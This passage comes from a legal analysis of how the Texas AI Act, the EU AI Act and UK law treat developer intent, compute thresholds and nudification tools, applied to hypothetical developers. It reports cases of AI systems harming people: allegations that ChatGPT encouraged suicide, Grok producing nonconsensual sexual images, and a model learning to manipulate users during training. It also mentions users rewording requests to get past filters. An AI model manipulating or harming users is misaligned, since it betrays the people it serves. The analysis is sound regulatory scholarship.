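If the attorney general finds a violation, the company gets written notice and 60 days to cure it. It avoids a lawsuit if it cures the violation, documents how, and changes its policies where necessary. It is unclear how a company would cure a harmful intent, but presumably it would withdraw the system or remove the offending feature. If so, a developer caught with a prohibited aim can sometimes stop and pay no penalty.

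A company that fails to cure a curable violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable violation and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. The maximum for a single uncurable violation is 0.01% of the Firm's annual revenue of $2 billion. The total could be far higher, because the Act does not specify whether a system used by a million people counts as one violation or a million.

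The Texas Legislature also provided several defences. A defendant is not liable if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovers its own violation through user feedback, testing, following state guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As worded, the Act also requires that the review uncovered the violation, though Driscoll, and Ferraro and Saber, treat following the NIST framework as protection in itself.

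These defences fit awkwardly with an intent requirement, since people rarely need testing to discover their own aims. They make more sense if a company can be liable for an aim that only some of its employees had.

The Act's prohibitions cover development, but the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. The attorney general may be able to get an injunction before deployment after learning of the system in time.

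### Certainty for business, and the first year of enforcement

The National Law Review describes the emphasis on intent as clear and potentially easier to put into practice than a risk-based law. That seems right for an ordinary employer. An employer that wants the best applicants and does not want to exclude anyone can use a hiring tool without an impact assessment and be fairly confident that it is not violating the Act. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) notes an overlap with conduct that is "otherwise illegal even absent the use of AI". The employer still has to follow other laws, and discrimination laws may apply to the tool's effects.

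Ferraro and Saber expected Texas to investigate many companies under the Act but punish few. Driscoll reported that by June 2026 the state had sued nobody under it and collected no penalties. Attorney General Ken Paxton was instead suing technology companies under a consumer-protection law, the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, describe how his office had already extended its use of that law well beyond traditional consumer protection. The Texas Tribune reported that he used it against Netflix, Meta, WhatsApp and Discord in May.

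Driscoll says the consumer law has a "lower proof threshold." The main difference is that the state generally has to show that a company misled consumers, which it can do by comparing advertisements with the product, rather than that the company wanted to hurt anyone. Texas used the same law in September 2024 to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company accused of making misleading claims about its products.

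The clearest test came on October 23, 2026, when Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters, the kinds of harm described in the AI Act's manipulation clause. But the suit relies on the deceptive-practices law, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis of the petition, lists two claims, one under that law and one under a Texas law on protecting children online. ChatGPT wrote the analysis, so it deserves some caution, but it matches the news reports.

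The allegations help explain the choice. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) quotes a press release in which Paxton's office accuses OpenAI of seeking to "amass large fortunes, despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". That describes a company that accepted harm for profit, whereas the manipulation clause applies only if the company aimed to encourage harm. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, far below the AI Act's maximum of $200,000. It also wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require outside approval of new models. OpenAI says it works with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards.

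Klibanoff also notes that Texas has taken no action against Musk over Grok, his company's chatbot, which people have used to make sexual deepfakes. The "sole intent" clause would be a poor basis for a case over the deepfakes under any attorney general, because Grok has many lawful uses. Critics may still suspect a political motive, because Musk has helped fund Paxton's Senate campaign.

The AI Act has been in force for less than a year and its complaint page is new, so the lack of cases does not prove that it is unenforceable. A single-purpose tool with incriminating advertisements would be a promising first target. The sceptics have the better argument about general-purpose models, and businesses enjoy certainty partly because a case against them would be hard to prove. Enforcement priorities may change soon. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that voters elected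 Johnson, a Democrat, as the next attorney general in November, and its *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* describes pledges of more regulation and consumer protection.

### The Act applied to the Firm, the Team and the Lab

Assume that all three developers have enough connection with Texas for the Act to apply.

The Firm can train its general-purpose model without filing anything, because using 3 × 10²⁶ operations triggers no duty under the Act. If the finished model recommends worse treatment for one ethnic group, the disparity alone will not prove a violation. If it talks a user into self-harm, the attorney general must show that the Firm aimed at such results. One complaint could still lead to a demand for documents. If the Firm advertises the model as safe for patients, the consumer-protection law poses a greater legal risk than the Act.

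The Act fits the Team better than any other developer, because the Team's training material is strong evidence that its sole intent was to produce illegal deepfakes. The December 2024 draft probably would not have covered the Team, because it exempted small businesses even from the ban on systems capable of making such images.

The Team could try to escape liability by adding a lawful function, such as generating landscapes, and claiming it had always intended both. It also faces no penalty before deployment. Once it puts the model's parameters online, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so a court might treat the violation as uncurable and impose a penalty of at least $80,000.

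The Lab wants to design vaccines, and none of the prohibitions covers its work. They would not cover it even if the Lab had ignored a colleague's warning that the model could help somebody make a virus more dangerous, because the Act does not prohibit recklessness.

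## The EU AI Act, which began with intended purpose and added a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It classifies most AI systems by their intended use, and the most advanced general-purpose models mainly by the computing power used to train them. The original plan relied on the use the provider had stated in writing, whereas the Texas legislature focused on what the developer was trying to achieve. A provider is a company, person or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Negotiators added the compute threshold late, because models with no particular use did not fit a law that classified systems by use.

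### The use the provider writes down

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as specified in the instructions for use, the promotional and sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). An inspector therefore determines the intended purpose from these sources, not from the provider's private intentions.

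Intended purpose largely decides whether a system is "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and assessment before sale. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. Suppose a company sells software that ranks documents by how well they match a description. The same code is high-risk if the company markets it in its brochure to employers for ranking job applications, but not if it markets it to shops for sorting customer reviews. A provider can still argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but the provider must document that assessment before sale and register the system.

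A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, rewrote this part of the Act in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. If that were the only test, a lift manufacturer could avoid high-risk status by describing its software as a convenience feature that learns which floors are busy. The legislators therefore kept a second, objective test. Whatever the manufacturer calls it, the software is a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, for example by opening the doors between floors.

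### Where the idea comes from, and the American version

Intended purpose is an old idea in European product law. An assessor cannot judge whether a product is safe or works well without knowing what people are supposed to do with it. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, a product enters service when it is first used for the purpose its maker intended.

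EU medical device law shows how much depends on the manufacturer's choice. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a company tried to stop a competitor from selling equipment for recording brain activity, because the equipment lacked the certification required for medical devices. The competitor replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The EU's Court of Justice held that a device for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if a hospital might find it useful.

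The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar term, "intended use", but accepts a wider range of evidence. Its regulations refer to the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling, which officials can infer from what a company says, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. In December 2024 the FDA warned several online sellers who had labelled semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy, for research use only. The agency concluded from their websites that they were selling a drug for people to take.

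The FDA's test has a limit too. Under a 2021 amendment, the agency does not treat a company as intending an unapproved use of an approved product solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way.

The two approaches would often lead to the same result because both take advertising into account. They could differ if the brochure for the document-ranking software never mentioned hiring but every customer was a recruitment agency. An FDA-style regulator could use the customer list as evidence of intended use. An EU inspector would have to find the hiring use in something the provider wrote or said, such as a sales email or the technical documentation.

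### Why general-purpose models did not fit

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the finished law, links their addition to the rapid spread of generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations.

A chatbot can rank job applicants, mark essays and discuss a patient's symptoms, but its provider may advertise it simply as an assistant. If the law classifies the chatbot by its stated purpose, it is not high-risk. If the law classifies it by every possible use, the provider has to prepare it for all the listed high-risk uses, including many that no customer wants. The law could instead put all the duties on the small company that turns the chatbot into a hiring tool, but that company has no access to the training data and cannot retrain the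 model.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, tried to fix the original scheme. Its December 2022 position would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to a high-risk use, with details to be set later. A provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. The provider of a popular chatbot would nearly always have such a reason, so the exception would either be useless or encourage providers to ignore signs of misuse.

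The European Parliament moved further from intended purpose in June 2023, when it proposed duties for every "foundation model", defined by broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models, mostly about documentation and copyright, and heavier ones on a small group that posed "systemic risk". The negotiators chose to identify that group by capability, with compute as the first indication of it.

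### How Article 51 works

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

Because ranking every new model against the best ones would be slow, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 100,000-chip cluster from the example in the first section would pass that threshold in about three days.

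Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines expect the provider to estimate the compute before the main training run begins, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the total compute, including any training after release.

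A provider can rebut the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model is much weaker than expected for its compute. The provider can support this with benchmark results or, before training, with forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations that performs well below the leading models has a reasonable case, which gets stronger as the leading models improve.

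The Commission also does not accept that safeguards make a model free of systemic risk, because a capable model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to manage. The provider's good intentions are irrelevant because the dispute is about what the model can do. Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

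The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The other criteria are test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. None of the criteria concerns the provider's aim. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

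Providers of models with systemic risk must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The 10²³ indicator and the one-third rule

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by reference to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, without a test for either. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission decided that it could not list the tasks and again used a compute threshold. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

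This is only an indicator, and the Commission gives examples of when to ignore it. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, because its range of tasks is narrow. A weather model trained with the same compute does not even meet the indicator, because it generates neither language nor pictures. A model trained with less compute can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

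Purpose influenced even this number. The Commission raised the figure after consulting the public, partly because it considered the smaller models among its earlier examples unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Non-commercial groups had trained these models only for research.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to CADE's summary, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, such a company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁶, ten times the systemic-risk threshold. Hardly any company that modifies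 a model will come near that. The rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but it does not cover a modification that removes a model's safeguards using little compute.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology changes, and the Act requires it to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary. The threshold is unchanged in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the Omnibus amendments as of July 27, 2026, and the page still directs readers to the 2025 guidelines.

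### Clauses that still depend on purpose

Several clauses of the Act still depend on intended purpose, and each gives someone a reason to describe a system differently.

The research exemption offers developers the most, because it frees those who qualify from every duty in the Act. Article 2(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page, exempts a system or model that a developer has "specifically developed" and started using "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI developer might therefore want to describe a model that helps its engineers build the next one as a research tool.

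Pistillo argues that the exemption is too narrow for that. The word "sole" excludes a model with a second use, and the model must have been both built and put to work for science. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, also contrast scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act still covers once the system is in use. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at factory scale. On this view, training a small model to study how deception arises would be science, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product development.

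Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and EU data-protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research. But if that wide reading applied here, nearly every AI company could claim the exemption, and the contrast with product-oriented research would serve no purpose. The narrow reading is better, though it is still hard to apply to a general discovery about training methods that the company later uses in a product.

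The military exclusion covers AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells face recognition only to an army therefore avoids the high-risk rules, but it loses the exclusion if it also sells the product to a shopping centre. It also loses the exclusion if it sells the product to the police for ordinary police work, which does not count as national security under the recitals. An inspector can check the customer list, so "exclusively" is easier to enforce than a test of the developer's aims. The exclusion refers only to AI systems, whereas the research exemption refers to systems and models, so a company that supplies a general-purpose model to a defence ministry cannot assume that its duties for the model disappear.

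Article 5, which bans certain practices outright, is harder to avoid by relabelling a system. The Commission's 2021 draft banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour. The final text covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of doing so, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Texas considered this wording in its December 2024 draft, then replaced it with an intent test. Under the European version, a company whose shopping assistant pressures confused elderly customers into ruinous purchases gains little by showing that it only intended the assistant to be helpful.

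The ban still refers to intent in one place, where it covers "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. A provider might argue that its model learned to manipulate people by itself during training. In its February 2025 guidance on prohibited practices, the Commission takes the view that the ban can cover such a system even if nobody intended the manipulation. That fits the words "or the effect", though a court may give "purposefully" more weight. The authority must also prove that the technique distorted behaviour and that harm followed or was likely, which is difficult before people have used the system.

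Article 25 deals with customers who change a system's purpose. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists three ways to take over the provider's role: putting one's own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing its intended purpose. The first two apply to systems that are already high-risk, and the third applies when the new purpose makes the system high-risk. An employer that sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role.

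The original provider normally has to help by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and added fines for breaking them, but it kept an exception for a provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid much of this work by adding one sentence to its terms of use. Unlike the Council's abandoned clause of 2022, the exception does not mention good faith. The main safeguard is that sales statements count as evidence of intended purpose. If the provider's staff pitch the assistant to personnel departments, the provider itself is offering a hiring tool, and the sentence in its terms will not help.

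### What applies after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It did not change the classification of general-purpose models.

| Rules | Main trigger | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | Aim, effect or use, depending on the practice | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Generality, with 10²³ operations as an indicator | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market before then |
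| Extra duties for systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Same dates |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child abuse images | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems with a listed use | Intended purpose | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Safety component, or the product itself | August 2, 2028 |

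As a result, the compute threshold already has legal effects, while the high-risk rules, which the drafters originally based on intended purpose, do not yet. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had until August 2, 2026 to comply with the rules for models, and the Commission can fine them from the same day. The delay also benefits products sold before the high-risk rules apply. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

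### The Act applied to the Firm and the Lab

The Firm plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the threshold. If it intends to offer the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating this figure, before training starts. Its stated aim of medical discovery does not affect the classification. It could try to prove that the model will be far weaker than the leading ones, but that would be difficult with so much compute, and investors may not welcome the claim. With annual revenue of $2 billion, the Firm risks a fine of up to about $60 million if it ignores the rules.

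The Firm might do better by keeping the model in-house and claiming the research exemption. But the exemption requires a model to be "specifically" developed for research, which could be hard to show for a general-purpose model that could equally well write contracts. The Firm could not claim the exemption once it sold access to anyone for other work. Even without the exemption, it is unsettled whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo argues that it often does, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, and a general-purpose model counts as on the market once it is part of such a system. But a recital excludes models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that discovers the drugs the Firm sells would probably be essential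 to a product.

If the Firm later sells a tool that uses the model to diagnose patients, intended purpose matters again. The tool would probably be a medical device and a high-risk system, so from August 2028 the Firm would have duties for the tool as well as for the model.

Training the Lab's vaccine model took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 20 times the indicator for a general-purpose model. But the model generates biological sequences, so it resembles the Commission's weather model and is probably not general-purpose. If so, the systemic-risk rules cannot apply, however dangerous the model's abilities are, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Vaccine design is not a listed high-risk use. The research exemption also very likely covers the model while it stays in the university.

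If the Lab sold access to a drug company, it could lose the exemption and still have no duties under the Act's rules for models or high-risk systems. Adding a text interface might bring the model within the Commission's indicator, but a model that only discusses proteins would still perform too narrow a range of tasks to count as general-purpose. The same training run would have used 20 times the compute threshold for reporting biological models in the 2023 US order, which has since been revoked.

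## Bans on AI tools that make sexual images, in the EU and the UK

In 2026 the EU and the UK both passed laws against AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, or of children. Some of these tools are apps built to undress people in photographs. Others are general image models that will do the same if a user asks. A purpose test works well for the apps, but legislators need another trigger to cover the general models, such as what a model can produce or which safeguards it lacks. The EU put both triggers into one article, while the UK created separate offences with different tests.

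### The Grok images

General models became the urgent problem early in 2026, when people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make fake images of real people partly undressed. Holder, a partner at the British law firm Kangs Solicitors, describes allegations that Grok made many such images, including some of children. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation.

On January 12 the British technology secretary announced plans to make creating or requesting fake intimate images a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from such content. These responses concerned platforms and users, so nobody had to establish why Grok's developers had built it. In February two ministers proposed a ban on the tools themselves and added it to a bill that already contained an offence covering tools for making child sexual abuse images (Hanson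 and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

The EU was revising its AI Act at the time. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include a ban, and the Council first added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the agreement that followed to the outrage over Grok.

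### The EU ban: purpose, or capability without safeguards

The EU AI Act's new rule regulates AI systems that make sexual content, though the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) summarises it as a ban on AI-generated sexual content. Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has prohibited supplying or using a system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing the intimate parts of an identifiable person, or showing such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The person's consent makes this lawful only if it is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

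A further paragraph limits both clauses. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

1. Making such material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
2. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

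Purpose alone therefore triggers the ban, but a provider may sell a model that could make these images if it has adequate safeguards. When the European Parliament approved the text, one of its lead negotiators, Michael McNamara, called it an "outright ban" on nudification apps (European Parliament, *AI Act*). That is accurate for apps built to undress people without their consent, but the rule for general models is closer to a safety standard.

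For users, the ban depends only on purpose. A designer who uses a poorly safeguarded model to make ordinary pictures does not break it, and neither does someone who gets a nude image by accident. The AI Act also does not regulate people who use AI privately, so criminal law has to deal with a man who uses AI at home to turn a photograph of his neighbour into a nude image.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate, according to the recitals, if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. That is more lenient than the article itself, which says "reliably prevent". If users submit a million undressing requests a month and the filters stop 99.9% of them, the system still produces 1,000 images.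 That might be acceptable under the recital, but not under a strict reading of the article. The Commission may settle the point in its guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### The UK offences: "made or adapted for use"

The UK Parliament finished its law sooner, with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* receiving Royal Assent on April 29, 2026. AI-made child abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but the fine-tuned models people use to make them were not, as a minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

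Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It also prohibits possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a file of model parameters as well as a finished app.

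The defendant has to prove any defence:

- People charged with possession can show that they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- People charged with possession or supply can show that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was.
- Anyone can show that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. Intelligence officers and people working for Ofcom have similar defences for their official functions.

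Internet companies that merely transmit or host other people's files are also protected, but a host must remove a generator promptly once it knows what the file is.

People who make or adapt a tool cannot use the defence of not knowing. Parliament may have assumed that nobody makes a tool "for" a use without knowing about that use. But Section 72 does not state whether what a tool is "for" depends on the maker's aim or the tool's features. The word "designed" is ambiguous in the same way.

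The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 offers some guidance on how to read section 72. It defines an offensive weapon partly as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person". English courts treat a flick knife as made for that use, but not an ordinary penknife, although both can wound. The 1953 Act separately covers ordinary articles that the carrier intends to use as weapons. Section 72 has no such extension, so a general image model does not become a prohibited generator merely because one of its users wants to make abuse images. The user would still commit an offence by making them.

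*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) resolves the ambiguity in "for use as" for tools that generate fake intimate images of adults. A person makes or supplies a tool for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. Consent matters only to the defence, under which the accused must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images of someone without that person's consent.

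| Rule | What makes a tool unlawful | Role of safeguards | Earliest stage covered | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible result | Decisive if the result was not the purpose | Release or first use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| UK, child abuse images (Section 72) | "Made or adapted for use" | None stated | Making or adapting | 5 years in prison | Not in force as of late August 2026 |
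| UK, intimate images of adults (Section 99) | A reasonable person's view of what the tool is for | Defence of "all reasonable steps" | Making or adapting | 3 years in prison | In force since June 29, 2026 |

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) also contains a pure intent test, in an offence of running or moderating an internet service "with the intention of facilitating" child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the maximum for making a generator, but prosecutors have to prove that intention. This offence was not in force in late August either.

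### Testing models for illegal images

A developer has to try to defeat its safeguards to find out whether they work. It can use photographs of consenting volunteers to test safeguards against sexual images of adults, but there is no lawful equivalent for child abuse images. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that British developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such images even when testing a model's safety. This liability gave careful developers a legal reason not to test whether their models could produce them.

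The bill originally let the government authorise tests to investigate child abuse image generators. In November 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) introduced a broader "technology testing defence" that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. PublicTechnology names AI developers and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. A company that runs the same tests without authorisation is not protected, even if its motives are good.

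The EU left more to its member states. Its ban on systems that make child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, and the recitals mention safety testing as an example. A provider that works in several countries may therefore have to check each country's law. The defence matters more in the EU than in the UK because the EU expects providers of general models to show that their safeguards work, which they can hardly do without testing.

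### A general model that makes the images anyway

Grok is a general assistant, so its intended purpose would not bring it under the EU ban. A regulator would have a stronger case under the second situation. If an inspector can upload a volunteer's photograph, type a short request and repeatedly get a nude image, the outcome is reproducible. After the events of early 2026, no provider of an image model could plausibly call that outcome unforeseeable. The remaining dispute would be about safeguards, and the provider's records of filters, tests and complaints would matter more than its aims.

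The EU ban did not apply in early 2026, so it does not cover what Grok did then. It might not cover many of the same images today either, because its recitals exclude realistic images of partly nude people whose intimate parts are not visible, such as a photo altered to show a woman in a bikini. If Grok's images were mostly of that kind, as "partially nudified" suggests, much of what provoked the ban falls outside it. English law on intimate images is somewhat wider, because it can treat breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed when only underwear covers them.

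Section 72 would probably not cover Grok even if it readily made abuse images of children. Grok's developers made it for conversation, search and general image editing, and the minister's focus on fine-tuned models suggests that Parliament had specialised tools in mind. A prosecutor could argue that a company "adapts" a model when it adds an image editor, but the company would reply that it adapted the model to edit pictures. Ofcom's powers over platforms are likely to be more useful here.

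Section 99 is less predictable because it also covers supply. A reasonable person would not regard an ordinary image editor as a nudification tool at launch, but might if thousands of users used it to undress strangers in photos and the company responded by advertising the feature. The company would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps, which would be hard for a developer that ignored complaints. The outcome still depends on how a court reads "for use as", since capability and poor safeguards are not enough alone. The EU wording is better suited to a general model because an authority does not have to argue that the model is for undressing people.

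### A fine-tune whose maker denies the purpose

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open image model on nude photographs of consenting professional models. The developer publishes the result as "Figure Study" and says it is for drawing fictional characters. Users soon discover that it can also edit holiday photographs to make the people in them appear nude.

The developer's denial of intent is a reasonable defence under the EU's first test, because intended purpose depends largely on the provider's own instructions and advertising. The denial helps much less under the second test, which bars the developer from supplying a tool that reliably undresses real people and has no adequate safeguards. Open release complicates the safeguards requirement, because users can delete a filter that runs on their own computers. The recitals make allowance for open-source releases in how a provider should correct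 misuse, but they do not excuse a provider that had no preventive measures.

The base model's provider may have a better argument, because the ban does not hold it responsible for images that users can make only after "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs probably counts, while rewording a request to get around a filter clearly does not. Small add-on files that anybody can download and install in a minute are harder to classify.

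In Britain, a court applying Section 99 could consider the sample pictures and the developer's messages and responses to complaints. The developer's statement about fictional characters would be evidence but would not be decisive. This protects the public from self-serving denials, though a sincere developer who chose sample pictures badly might have to rely on the defence of reasonable steps.

The two laws differ most if "Figure Study" can also make sexual images of children. The developer adapted the model using only photographs of adults, but the base model could already depict children, and the combination may produce abuse images that nobody intended. The EU ban applies if this output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Section 72 probably does not apply, because it is hard to argue that the developer adapted the model *for* that use.

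### Why purpose is easier to prove here

When a tool was built to undress people, the product itself is usually evidence of that purpose. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a typical service, in which the user registers with an email address, gets the first few images free and uploads an ordinary portrait. An app that turns a portrait into a nude has an obvious purpose. Its name, sample images and advertisements often confirm it, since customers have to be able to find the tool. Outsiders can collect this evidence too. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about their part in distributing such apps.

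Training images are as good evidence of intent under these bans as under the Texas Act, because whoever fine-tunes a model chooses a small set of examples of what it should do. But swimwear catalogues, medical photographs and paintings can also give a general model the ability to undress people in images, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

Tools for making child abuse images have almost no lawful use, so their makers have few innocent explanations to offer. But a maker can delete the training images and give the file a meaningless name. Investigators would then have to generate images to find out what the tool does, which is why Britain's defence for criminal investigations matters. Such a test shows what the model can do, but a prosecutor under Section 72 must still connect that ability to the maker's purpose.

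### The bans applied to the Team

The Team is fine-tuning an open-weight model to make sexual images of real people who have not consented. Under Section 99, its members can already be guilty in Britain once they have adapted the model, even if they never release it. A reasonable person who saw their training material would have little doubt about the model's purpose, and they could not claim to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent a use they intended. If they are also training it to make such images of children, Section 72 would cover that work once the government brings it into force.

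The EU ban applies later, when the Team supplies the model or uses it. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 5. If the Team publishes only a file of parameters, it could argue that a model without an interface is not yet an "AI system", and that a free upload by hobbyists does not place anything on the market. Those arguments would be much weaker if the Team ran a website where people upload photographs. A neutral name and an empty instruction page would not help the Team much, because the model's training and abilities bring it under the second test.

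Adding a landscape generator would make no difference under the EU's second test and would probably not change a reasonable person's view in Britain, though it might help the Team under Texas's "sole intent" clause.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that the EU's maximum fine for small companies is the lower of the two amounts, not the higher. If the Team earns €100,000 a year, its maximum fine would be €7,000, far less than the $80,000 minimum in Texas for a violation that cannot be cured. Authorities can also order a system off the market, and member states can prosecute the Team under their criminal laws.

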